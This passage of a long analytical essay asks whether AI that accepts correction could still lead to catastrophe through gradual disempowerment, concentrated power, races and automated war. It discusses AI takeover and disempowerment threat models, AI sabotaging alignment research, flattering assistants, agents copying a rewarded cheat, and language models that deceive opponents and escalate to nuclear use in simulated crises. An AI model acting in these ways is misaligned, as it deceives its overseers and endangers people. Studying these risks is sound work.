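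As in the Production Web without resistance, the people in charge could prevent this with an order, in this case to reserve some farmland and electricity for humans. Everyone could therefore be absolutely disempowered only if no human still had the authority to give such an order, or if those who had it refused to use it even to feed themselves. Most people could be absolutely disempowered much more easily, because a small group could keep enough land for itself and leave everyone else to buy what they need on the market.

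### How well aligned would the AI have to be?

Davidson can construct coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment. In notes he describes as very rough, he guesses that these scenarios are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that a slow process gives people time to respond as problems emerge. Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent. His figure isn't directly comparable with Davidson's, because he thinks that in the most likely future, gradual disempowerment begins but an alignment failure or a much faster takeover happens before it is complete.

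Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such AI. Davidson would be much less worried, especially if the AI resolved conflicts as well as a fairly competent human would. Kulveit accepts that the danger would go away if "aligned" meant that AI carried out what humanity would want after careful reflection.

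Davidson finds gradual disempowerment most plausible if AI persistently fails to serve people's interests without scheming against them. In a scenario he worked out, about 20 companies develop frontier AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People choose assistants that flatter them and give them an edge over others, while companies stop offering AI that is truthful about where this is leading. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent systems that return a tiny amount of value to humans and spend more than 99 percent on their own aims. People survive, so they have no urgent reason to unite, and many deny that anything is wrong. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large cultural change unlikely.

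He also doubts that AI would stay in this middle range for long. He expects companies to have millions of AI systems work on alignment for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. If these systems were aligned enough to make some progress, they could help build better-aligned successors, which would make progress faster. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI resisting its overseers, which is a different scenario.

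Davidson also considers a third possibility, in which the AI is bad at helping with alignment, though not deliberately, because its training rewarded work that looked good. He thinks people would probably notice, since the AI would do nothing to hide the problem. But alignment might also become harder as AI became more intelligent and its work more complicated, so that progress never caught up. Or researchers might learn how to make AI truthful, but companies might find that customers preferred flattery. Both scenarios fit the premise that AI never resists correction. The flattery scenario could happen even if every technical problem were solved, but it requires nearly everyone to keep choosing the flattering product, including the people who own the companies and have the most to lose.

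One of the paper's defenders suggested a simpler reason why people might choose badly. Someone could accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over their domain and does as it pleases. Davidson replied that this involves misaligned AI, because the person could instead leave everything to an AI that represented their interests. The defender answered that the person might have to trade control later for power now, and that those who chose power now would put pressure on everyone else. People would be giving up control voluntarily, so no AI would have to resist them. But many people seem unlikely to accept the bargain unless an AI that served their interests after the hundred years was much more expensive.

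### Would rule by a few people be existential?

If Davidson is right, non-resisting AI is most likely to disempower most people by leaving a few others in control. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) distinguishes this from both AI takeover and gradual disempowerment. Power is already very unequal, but over two billion people live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1 percent of the world's income. Advanced AI could remove these limits on how concentrated power can become. If a few people chose the goals of the AI systems that ran the economy, government and military, they could make all the important decisions about the future. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the article, ranks this among the world's most pressing problems.

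An outcome can be terrible without being an existential catastrophe. On one view, humanity keeps its potential as long as some humans are in control, because they could still build a good future, share their power or leave it to wiser successors. They might also be generous with their wealth. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* mentions that a roughly 70,000-fold increase in wealth would be enough to give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That is about 16 doublings, which would not take long if the economy doubled every few months.

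The same essay still regards a static society under a locked-in ruling caste as a bad outcome, and adds that the powerful would have less incentive to care about anyone else. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) counts the concentration of power in a handful of people as one way for humanity to permanently lose its influence over the direction of civilisation. This makes sense only if "humanity" means people in general, since the rulers would have enormous influence.

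A reader of GideonF's essay, Vladimir Nesov, asked which civilisation humans would have to direct. People usually consider themselves free if they control their own lives, and a country can be sovereign without governing its neighbours. Humans might keep a rich, self-governing society inside a much larger one run by AI. On this view, losing control of the larger civilisation would not be a catastrophe in itself, though people would still need some assurance that the AIs would leave them alone.

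In a comment on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regard that as bad. A reader made a similar case under Millidge's essay, and somebody asked whether he would also hand over all his belongings, since any takeover looks acceptable to people who have decided to value whoever wins. The reply is fair, but it doesn't refute the view that AI systems could have lives worth caring about. Duvenaud answers that existing humans should keep the decision, and that they can choose to create a future full of artificial minds if they come to think it would be best.

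The verdict therefore depends on what "potential" requires:

| What humanity's potential requires | A few people rule permanently | AI runs the world and people live comfortably |
|---|---|---|
| That some humans steer | Not existential | Existential |
| That people in general have influence | Existential | Existential |
| That people govern their own affairs | Existential unless the rulers allow it | Not existential if they keep self-government |
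| That the future goes well for all who can benefit, including AI | Depends on the rulers | Depends on how the AI uses its power |

Under Greaves's expected-value definition, whether the takeover is existential also depends on the threshold and on what the rulers are expected to do. Suppose humanity's present prospects are worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, and the rulers are equally likely to build a future worth 80 or to waste it, leaving a value of 0. The expected value is then 40, so the takeover destroys 60 percent of what humanity could expect. That is existential if the threshold is 50 percent, but not if it is 90 percent. Someone who thought the rulers would almost certainly be cruel would count the takeover as existential at either threshold, and a future of lasting misery could be worse than extinction.

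How dangerous non-resisting AI appears depends heavily on the definition of existential catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers in Davidson's ratio, that there is a 1 percent chance of all humans losing power to aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of a few people taking permanent control. The risk is 1 percent if only the first outcome counts, but 6 percent for someone who also expects half of all such rulers to ruin the future. AI that obeys its rulers perfectly would not reduce that 6 percent risk.

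## Would obedient and truthful AI help people coordinate in time?

Davidson's rulers would keep their power partly because truthful AI advisers would warn them before they lost it. Truthful AI might give similar warnings about the other failures. In the Production Web, somebody's AI could have said where things were heading long before the drinking water ran out, and if every AI accepts correction, the people it told could have ordered a change. This is the strongest argument that failures would be recoverable if AI never resisted correction. It holds only if the warning is accurate and the people who hear it want to act. If acting alone would harm them too much, they also have to trust their rivals to act.

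### Warning the governments that matter

Carl Shulman made this argument in 2021, in the discussion under Critch's essay on the Production Web. He started by noting that few governments would have to act. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

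Shulman then supposed that a government's own AI would at least not blatantly lie about the coming extermination of humanity. Superintelligent advisers would tell leaders that conflict or unregulated AI was likely to kill them along with everyone else. Within each country, the advisers would help the government stop any company whose AI tried to overthrow it. Internationally, a handful of powers could force a slowdown, because they would be few enough to bargain and could give up a lot of growth while staying ahead of smaller powers. Shulman compared the leaders' motive to the fear of nuclear war, which threatens them personally, rather than to altruistic concern about the climate.

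He added that the situation could change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could prevent it. He conceded that even with aligned advisers, the United States and China "might well wreck the world" by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He was more confident that competition between company boards could end in extinction only if AI had badly failed the companies and governments it worked for.

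Critch asked him how confident he was that American and Chinese culture would avoid a race to the bottom. Critch's own estimates were at least 10 percent for extinction through such a race and at most about 3 percent for a takeover by a single power. Both had fallen significantly in about three years, because computer scientists had begun to discuss the harm AI could do and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

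These were one researcher's opinions in 2021, and Critch later became much more pessimistic. In the discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch gave a 35 percent chance that people die out because they lose control of one of the first AGI systems, and a further 50 percent chance that they die out because they gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI. Together, these estimates put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 85 percent.

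Critch's main answer to Shulman was that the leaders would never hold the crucial meeting, because each step of the change would be too small to alarm them in time, as in the story of the two rival cultures. This is a reasonable description of how officials miss slow changes, but a good AI adviser could add up the small steps and predict where they would lead in ten years. Critch's answer therefore holds only if the AI can't predict that far ahead, nobody asks it, or nobody acts on what it says.

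### Would leaders listen?

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman used the COVID-19 pandemic to explain what good advice could do. Local officials in Wuhan may have played down the first cases because bad news could hurt their careers. If the national leadership had trusted an AI adviser, those officials could have followed its advice without being blamed. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control stopped others from testing for the virus while it developed its own test, which was faulty. An AI could have told the president which rule was holding up the tests and how the delay would affect his chances of re-election.

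Shulman's argument doesn't require leaders to become wiser or kinder, because the AI advisers he describes appeal to self-interest. Leaders could trust the advice because their own allies would have built or checked the AI. Shulman also thinks the political effect would be enormous if even 5 percent of voters switched parties because of such advice.

But the pandemic also shows that a correct warning can achieve little. Experts had warned for years that a pandemic was likely, and Shulman himself says it would have been worth spending $100 billion a year to prevent one. He answers that politicians and the public couldn't easily tell which experts to believe, whereas an AI could earn a reputation for being right.

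Duvenaud described one way to test this in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He and several colleagues are training language models only on text written before a certain date, such as 1930, and checking how much probability the models assign to real headlines from 1940. If a forecasting method predicted past events well, people would have more reason to believe its predictions about the 2030s. He hopes politicians could then justify cooperation that requires sacrifices by citing a neutral source that everyone already used. The project's main difficulty has been keeping later knowledge out of the old text. Duvenaud also expects the future to be harder to predict than the past because the world is changing faster.

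People might also prefer not to know the truth. Shulman points out that nobody advertises a service that lies to its customers, and that even the Soviet newspaper Pravda was named after the Russian word for truth. But someone who is certain of their politics or religion could ask an AI to help them stay certain. It might choose their news, explain away awkward facts, and early on steer them away from thinking about how they had set it up. This AI would be perfectly obedient and would accept correction, but its user would become less and less likely to correct it.

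How much an AI's warning would help depends on what the warning is about. One reader of Critch's healthcare essay argued that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They mainly need to agree that extinction is coming and on which policies would prevent it, and AI could help them do both. At least while the people in charge expect to die too, the reader's view seems more plausible than Critch's expectation that a growing and powerful group will be content with extinction. A warning that people were losing influence would probably have less effect, because many people might not mind losing it.

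Honest advice from an AI can also be wrong. Another participant in the 2021 discussion suggested that leaders might see their AI succeed at many tasks, assume it was equally good at handling a hostile rival, and let it lead them into an automated war. Shulman thought an AI capable enough for leaders to trust it with nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast that risk.

### An AI that extends its user

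The argument resumed in 2025 after "Gradual Disempowerment" was published. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agreed with the paper and thought the case was even stronger than the paper claims. He divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. In the second, they have to stay in control of a world full of AI more capable than they are, and he thinks nobody knows how to do that even if the first phase goes perfectly. He also doubts that people who can't agree to pause AI development could agree to limit its use, which would take far more intrusive rules.

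A commenter, apparently the alignment researcher John Wentworth, replied that corrigibility would solve the second problem. A corrigible AI, in his sense, works as an extension of its user. He compared it to gaining prosthetic legs rather than being carried in a sedan chair. People with such AI would become more capable themselves instead of depending on something more capable. He acknowledged that corrigibility was still a concept, far from a technical plan.

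Corrigibility can mean something more specific than an AI helping people understand and correct it. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024), an essay by Wentworth and a colleague, compares a corrigible system to a screwdriver. A good tool solves the user's problem without side effects, and lets the user see what is happening and change course. The essay also says that users must work out for themselves what they want, because a tool can't decide what they should want and then do it. A corrigible AI could therefore draft a treaty to save a river, but its user would have to decide that the river was worth a treaty. It would work equally well for a user who wanted to drain the river before others did.

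Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who agreed with Wentworth, wondered whether Duvenaud and his co-authors doubted that everyone would get an AI that served them, or expected people to lose power even if everyone did. Duvenaud confirmed that it was the second. He wrote that even fully aligned representatives won't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. He wasn't certain of this, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

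His first example is a group of small states in an arms race, each with an AGI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, but they might also compete to be the first to make a threat they can't take back, so that the others have to give way. States with less sophisticated diplomats might refuse a fair compromise because they suspected a trap they couldn't see.

In Duvenaud's other example, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who work earnestly on their behalf. Other people and organisations in the city care only about their own growth, and because they don't spend time helping monkeys, they get richer than the representatives. Companies bid for the forest and the government taxes it. Eventually even the monkeys who own index funds have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

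Duvenaud invited readers to say where the comparison fails, and it seems to fail if AI never resists correction. The monkeys lose the forest because most humans in the city don't take orders from any monkey. If every human there worked for some monkey and stopped when told, the rent would go to other monkeys. Monkeys as a group would then keep the forest, though some of them could still end up owning all of it.

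Another of Duvenaud's scenarios fits the premise better, because the AI accepts every correction it gets, but the people correcting it disagree. A government starts using a slightly superhuman AGI. Some officials want its instructions to put world peace first and others want the country first, so it gets a muddled mixture. The AGI never manages to arrange global cooperation, while factions at home keep fighting over the right to rewrite its instructions. It eventually concentrates on the growth of one power structure and leaves everyone else permanently marginalised.

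### Who would ask for advice?

Greenblatt thinks people could keep their power without much coordination, because selfishness would be enough. A shareholder, a board member or a minister could ask an AI whether a new arrangement would leave them powerless, and vote against the arrangement if so. They could let AI make all the daily decisions, as long as people ultimately decided how to spend the profits. He admits that everyone's selfish choices could in principle hurt everyone else so much that no human kept any power, but he hasn't seen a plausible story in which this happens with aligned AI.

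Kulveit asked who "we" are in the claim that we would ask the AI for advice. He imagined a citizen whose AI agrees that people are gradually losing power and says that only a massive reform of the government would help. It then says that advice on destabilising the government would be illegal and that government-aligned systems are monitoring the conversation, and it offers tips on mental health instead.

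An AI that obeys the law in this way accepts the authority of the people in charge, so Kulveit's story fits the premise. But in a democracy people can legally campaign for very large reforms, so the AI could refuse to help with a riot and still explain how to found a political party. Kulveit's story could happen only under a government that has already restricted such advice. Duvenaud expects governments to try to restrict it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he predicted political fights over what lawful AI may say, including which groups it may help people organise with or against. Greenblatt's ministers would still get good advice in such a country, because they would write the rules.

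Another participant imagined two teams, each with humans and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B tells its AI to do the same while keeping its humans in charge. The participant expected Team A to win and its humans to lose control.

Greenblatt answered that if alignment is solved, Team B's AI can pursue power in exactly the same way and still let the humans decide what to do with the winnings. Keeping the humans alive would take only a tiny fraction of its resources, so Team B would have almost an even chance. He then worked out what would happen if alignment wasn't solved. Suppose Team B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and pauses for a month to work on alignment, with a 50 percent chance of success. It stays in front only if it started more than a month ahead, so its chance of winning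 with aligned AI is

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

A month's delay would therefore cut its chances from one in two to one in six. Greenblatt sees this as a one-time setback, caused by the failure to solve alignment rather than by gradual disempowerment. The other participant expected people to face the choice repeatedly, because it takes a lot of resources to establish that an AI is aligned, even when it is. The problem remains if AI never resists correction, because a careful team would still want proof that the AI will stop when told before relying on it, and a reckless team wouldn't wait.

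The same participant described a case in which a truthful warning changes nothing. An aligned AI tells its owners that it can build a successor that will let them win, but there is only a 90 percent chance that the successor will be aligned. The owners accept because they think they will otherwise lose to someone else.

### A race in which both sides know the odds

A simple game with invented numbers shows why both sides might accept such an offer. Two countries are competing for a future worth 100 points. Each chooses whether to race or to pause, which keeps people in charge but slows the country down. If they make the same choice, they share the points equally. If only one races, the country that races gets 90 and the other gets 10. Racing can also cause a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and the chance of this is 30 percent if one country races and 50 percent if both do.

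The table gives the average number of points that a country can expect:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 50 | 7 |
| It races | 63 | 25 |

If the rival pauses, racing is worth 63 points (70 percent of 90) instead of 50. If the rival races, racing is worth 25 points instead of 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up with 25 points when they could have had 50. Truthful advisers could show both governments the whole table, including the 50 percent chance of catastrophe, and neither would have a selfish reason to stop. Duvenaud worries about this possibility. He writes that people might be fine if coordination is easy, but that if it is hard they might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

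A more alarming forecast would change the countries' incentives. If a country that raced alone had more than about a 44 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, racing alone would be worth less than the 50 points it could get from a joint pause. Suppose the risk is 50 percent with one racer and 80 percent with two. A country that expects its rival to pause now does better by pausing too (50 points against 45), but one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (10 points against 5). Neither country would gain by cheating on a joint pause, but each would pause only if it were confident enough that the other would too. If any race were certain to cause the catastrophe, neither country could gain by racing.

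Shulman's argument is therefore strongest when AI can tell leaders that they will almost certainly die soon. It is much weaker if AI honestly forecasts a 30 percent risk, or a comfortable future in which the leaders' grandchildren have no influence.

Governments could also change the game themselves. Suppose each country can inspect the other, and if it catches the other racing, it starts racing early enough to cancel the cheat's advantage. With a probability d of getting caught, cheating is worth

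63 × (1 − d) + 25 × d = 63 − 38d

This falls below 50 once d exceeds about 34 percent. Inspection can therefore work even if it misses most cheating, but it would not help a country that found out about the cheating too late to catch up.

Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose the countries face a long series of smaller choices with payoffs in the same proportions, and each responds to a betrayal by racing from then on. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, cooperation is worthwhile when

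50 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 63 + 25δ ÷ (1 − δ)

which again works out at about 34 percent or more. Countries could use this to limit many small reductions in human oversight, because each would have time to respond to the other. It doesn't help when one victory would settle everything, because the loser never gets another turn.

An enforceable penalty is the simplest solution. A penalty of more than 13 points would make a country prefer to pause if its rival paused, and a penalty of more than 18 would make it prefer to pause whatever its rival did.

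In Vaid's experiments, an honest warning did little to stop AI agents from copying a cheat that had visibly been rewarded. This gives some reason to think that rewards matter more than warnings, but it is only a rough parallel because the agents were solving programming problems rather than negotiating.

### Whose promise could a rival believe?

Truthful AI can warn leaders, and most leaders who expected to die would already want to act. AI that merely accepts correction guarantees neither the warning nor the will to act, but a decision to stop will work. Trust between rivals is harder to establish. Within a country, the government can impose the penalty that the game requires, but no government has authority over both the United States and China. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that people have historically paid for large public goods through governments that force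 everyone to contribute, since each person would rather let the others pay.

Smarter negotiators wouldn't necessarily fix this, because people often know which deal they want but can't enforce it. A commenter in another online discussion gave the example of universities, which reward academics for publishing papers because papers are easy to count. An agreement to reward work on the most important problems would be better, but nobody could check whether people were keeping to it.

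AI could make some agreements easier to check. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that AI may be more transparent than humans, so people could verify how a system works and prove it to each other. Inspectors might one day be able to check a president's AI for secret plans, which no one can do with a president's mind. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues rely on verification in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what they think should happen. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the United States and China agree in this scenario to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both are complying. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade spent solving alignment and spreading power widely.

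The number of powers also matters. At a conference Duvenaud helped organise, one speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant answered with a model in which only two powers could reach a stable balance and still spend a lot on welfare. The model supports Shulman's emphasis on a handful of governments and his concern about what would happen if small countries and companies caught up.

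However, obedience makes a government's promise to keep a treaty harder to believe, because an AI that always yields to its own government will break the treaty as soon as the government tells it to. Foreign inspectors could confirm that the AI accepts every correction and still not know what its next orders would be. In the interview with Duvenaud, Rob Wiblin recalled a proposal of Shulman's that would avoid this problem. Two countries would jointly inspect an AI until both were satisfied that it had no secret loyalties, then give it the military power to enforce their agreement on both of them.

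This AI would have to refuse an order from either government to ignore a violation. It would fit the premise that AI never resists correction only if the two governments controlled it jointly, so that it accepted only corrections they both agreed on. Wiblin noted that a joint enforcer could be bad if the agreement was bad. For example, the two governments might agree to divide the world between them, and the AI would then enforce that agreement on everyone else. Duvenaud supports developing better ways to coordinate, but warns that AI systems may be able to use them more easily than people can.

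## Could AI that accepts correction do damage too fast or too great to undo?

Inspections, treaties and penalties all take time to work. If an automated system can do its damage in ten minutes, an order to stop that arrives a minute later won't prevent the damage, even if the system obeys. Stopping the system also wouldn't recall a missile it had already launched.

### The Flash War

Critch tells a short story about this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two countries develop AI to monitor foreign arsenals, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous weapons, each hoping to deter the other from attacking.

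In version 1a, each country sets its system to respond to a perceived attack by automatically annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In version 1b, each country appoints people to monitor the system and publicly instructs them to retaliate in the same way. Country A's system malfunctions here too and misinforms one of the monitoring teams, and everyone dies.

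According to Critch, the cause in both versions is that the countries deter major threats with major threats. A false alarm is this dangerous only because the countries distrust each other, have no way to de-escalate, and have promised to respond with annihilation. One could still call the war an accident, and a more reliable detector would make it less likely.

Both versions fit the premise that no AI resists correction. In 1b the AI can't fire a weapon, and does harm only because people believe it. But the two versions need not be equally likely. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a convincing false alarm. With automatic retaliation, the chance of war over 50 years is about 39 percent. If the human teams in 1b recognised nine out of ten false alarms, the chance would be about 5 percent.

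People have caught such errors before. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, describes how in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that the United States had launched five missiles. Protocol required him to report it, which Rodriguez thinks would almost certainly have led to retaliation. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and didn't pass the warning on. Critch's teams would find this harder, because their governments have publicly told them to retaliate. A non-resisting AI could also point out that a five-missile attack made no sense, and would have to give way only if its operators overruled it.

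Official policy is closer to version 1b than to 1a. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Competition could weaken that commitment. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines that made faster but worse decisions.

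Faster decisions may not help much with nuclear weapons. A missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, no matter how quickly a computer launches it, and a country whose submarines would survive an attack doesn't have to respond immediately. Speed matters more in cyberwarfare and drone combat, and those conflicts could spread. For example, an automated cyberattack might accidentally breach the computers that control a country's nuclear weapons, and that country could mistake the breach for preparation for a first strike.

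### Honest advisers who are wrong about war

The participant who warned Shulman that leaders might overrate their AI's skill at war described a version of the Flash War that could happen even if the AI systems mostly tried to do what their leaders wanted:

1. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI because they wrongly believe it is extremely good at them.
2. The AI systems commit themselves to retaliate at the slightest provocation. They tell their leaders about this and persuade them, in good faith, that it is the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe.
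3. Something triggers the commitments. The fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that the AI still has a better chance of winning than they do.
4. Each side's AI is unsure how determined the other is, and both bargain badly. They fight until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery.

Shulman expected AI trusted with nuclear weapons to be able to forecast this risk. He mainly doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems this incompetent. Failed bargaining could still lead to mutual destruction, but the AI should have told its leaders how likely this was.

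The other participant was less confident in human leaders. Competition might rush them into using AI before anyone had tested it properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies in the past.

Shulman's reply is strong if the AI simply has poor judgment, but weaker if it forecasts most things well, because nobody can check its forecasts of nuclear war against a long record of nuclear wars. A careful system would report this uncertainty, but leaders told that the risk was somewhere between 1 and 30 percent might still take the gamble.

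The participant also distinguished whether leaders could take back control from whether they would want to. If AI never resists correction, leaders can always take back control. But a country that switched off its own AI in the middle of a battle would face an enemy whose AI was still fighting, so its leaders might leave theirs on even if they regretted ever having used it.

A third person in the discussion took comfort from the many times that nuclear war nearly happened and didn't, which suggest that something works strongly against the worst outcome. This is some evidence of safety, but people made the decisions in those crises, and most of them were afraid of dying.

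### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose what it would really do. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

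At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for use on the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, somebody threatened strategic strikes, the kind that could destroy the enemy's cities. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
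|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 described its plan as "controlled" and "strictly limited" on the turn that became an all-out nuclear attack.

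GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. A government that had tested it only in crises without a deadline would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

The results fit the part of the story in which AI systems bargain badly. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models also deceived each other. Once a crisis had become serious, Claude usually did something more aggressive than it had announced. Such deception is compatible with the premise that the AI never resists correction, because an AI can deceive an enemy while accepting every order from its own government.

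However, the rules of the game encouraged much of this behaviour. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, and made one leader a dramatic gambler with a high tolerance for risk. The percentages are rough because there were only 21 games. There was also no human leader who could reject the models' choices.

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked models for advice on separate situations. Experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, which cover crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

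In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

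A small risk per decision can add up over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision independently had a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 27 percent of games of that length would include it. Reaching Payne's 95 percent would require a chance of about 9 percent per decision, so repetition explains only part of the difference between the studies.

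The advice also varied between runs. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. A president who asked the same question twice might get a nuclear threat the first time and a conventional one the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

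Recommendations also depended on the country. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in military doctrine. GLM and Gemini also declined to cooperate on arms control in about 70 percent of their answers. But the models had only two options, and many real negotiators would offer cooperation with conditions. When the researchers let the models reject both options in a small follow-up, they did so in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

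Jensen and colleagues didn't ask human experts the same questions, so their results can't show whether the models were more warlike than people. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies. Neither study tested how often leaders would follow bad advice when they had only minutes to decide, which is what matters most for the Flash War.

### A crash that people reversed

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and rebounded within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent, mostly within minutes. One cause was a fund manager's automated program that was selling E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., as buyers became scarce.

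The trouble spread to individual shares. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, counted more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by more than 60 percent from those moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000. Yet the main indices ended the day only about 3 percent down.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade, stopped trading in them for five seconds. Buyers began to return, and prices stabilised and then rose, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. Nobody had to correct the program for the market to recover, because the pause had given other traders time to respond.

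People then undid some of the losses. According to the SEC, the exchanges agreed after the markets closed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price at or before 2:40, which affected 286 securities. Someone who had sold at half price got nothing back, because a 50 percent drop was below the threshold.

The safeguards had gaps. None of the circuit breakers meant to halt the whole market went off that day, according to the official report quoted in Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash*. In June the SEC approved a rule that halts trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

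The crash shows that people can recover from a failure that happens faster than they can think. But they had installed the pause beforehand, and the exchange had authority over both buyers and sellers. The damage was also mostly financial, and trades can be cancelled. Two countries at war have no such authority above them, and deaths can't be reversed. One online commenter imagined a military equivalent in which autonomous weapons started an all-out war by mistake and stopped almost immediately, but only after 100 million people had died. That would be a terrible catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it, since it would have lost a little over 1 percent of its population.

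Governments could try to build their own circuit breakers. For example, two rivals might program their weapons to stop for an hour whenever fighting reached an agreed level. AI that never resists correction would carry out the pause, but like a treaty, the pause would be reliable only if neither government could cancel it alone.

### Many small harms and one shock

A collapse might also begin with harms that seem too small to be existential. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden and overwhelming, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. In an accumulative one, smaller harms, usually classed as ethical or social risks, build up past a critical threshold.

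Kasirzadeh contrasts this with Ord's definition of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". The two views could describe the same collapse, because a historian could blame either the final shock or the decades of decline that left society unable to withstand it. Greaves's definition, which compares the value of humanity's prospects before and after, allows for both.

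Suppose a country's ability to cope with disasters starts at 100 points, and the country collapses if it falls below 50. The points stand for things like spare power stations, trained engineers, savings, and public trust in official warnings. Each year, fraud, cyberattacks and lost skills caused by AI remove 6 points, and people restore 5. In the first year, an earthquake that removed 40 points would leave the country with about 60. Eleven years later, the country would have 89 points, and the same earthquake would leave it with 49, so it would collapse.

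If people could restore 6 points a year instead of 5, the country would never weaken. Accumulative risk therefore depends on harm outpacing repair for a long time. AI that accepts correction should make repair easier, since a bank or a power company could order its system to stop causing the problem. But each harm might seem too minor to fix, and if different ministries are responsible for different harms, nobody might add them up.

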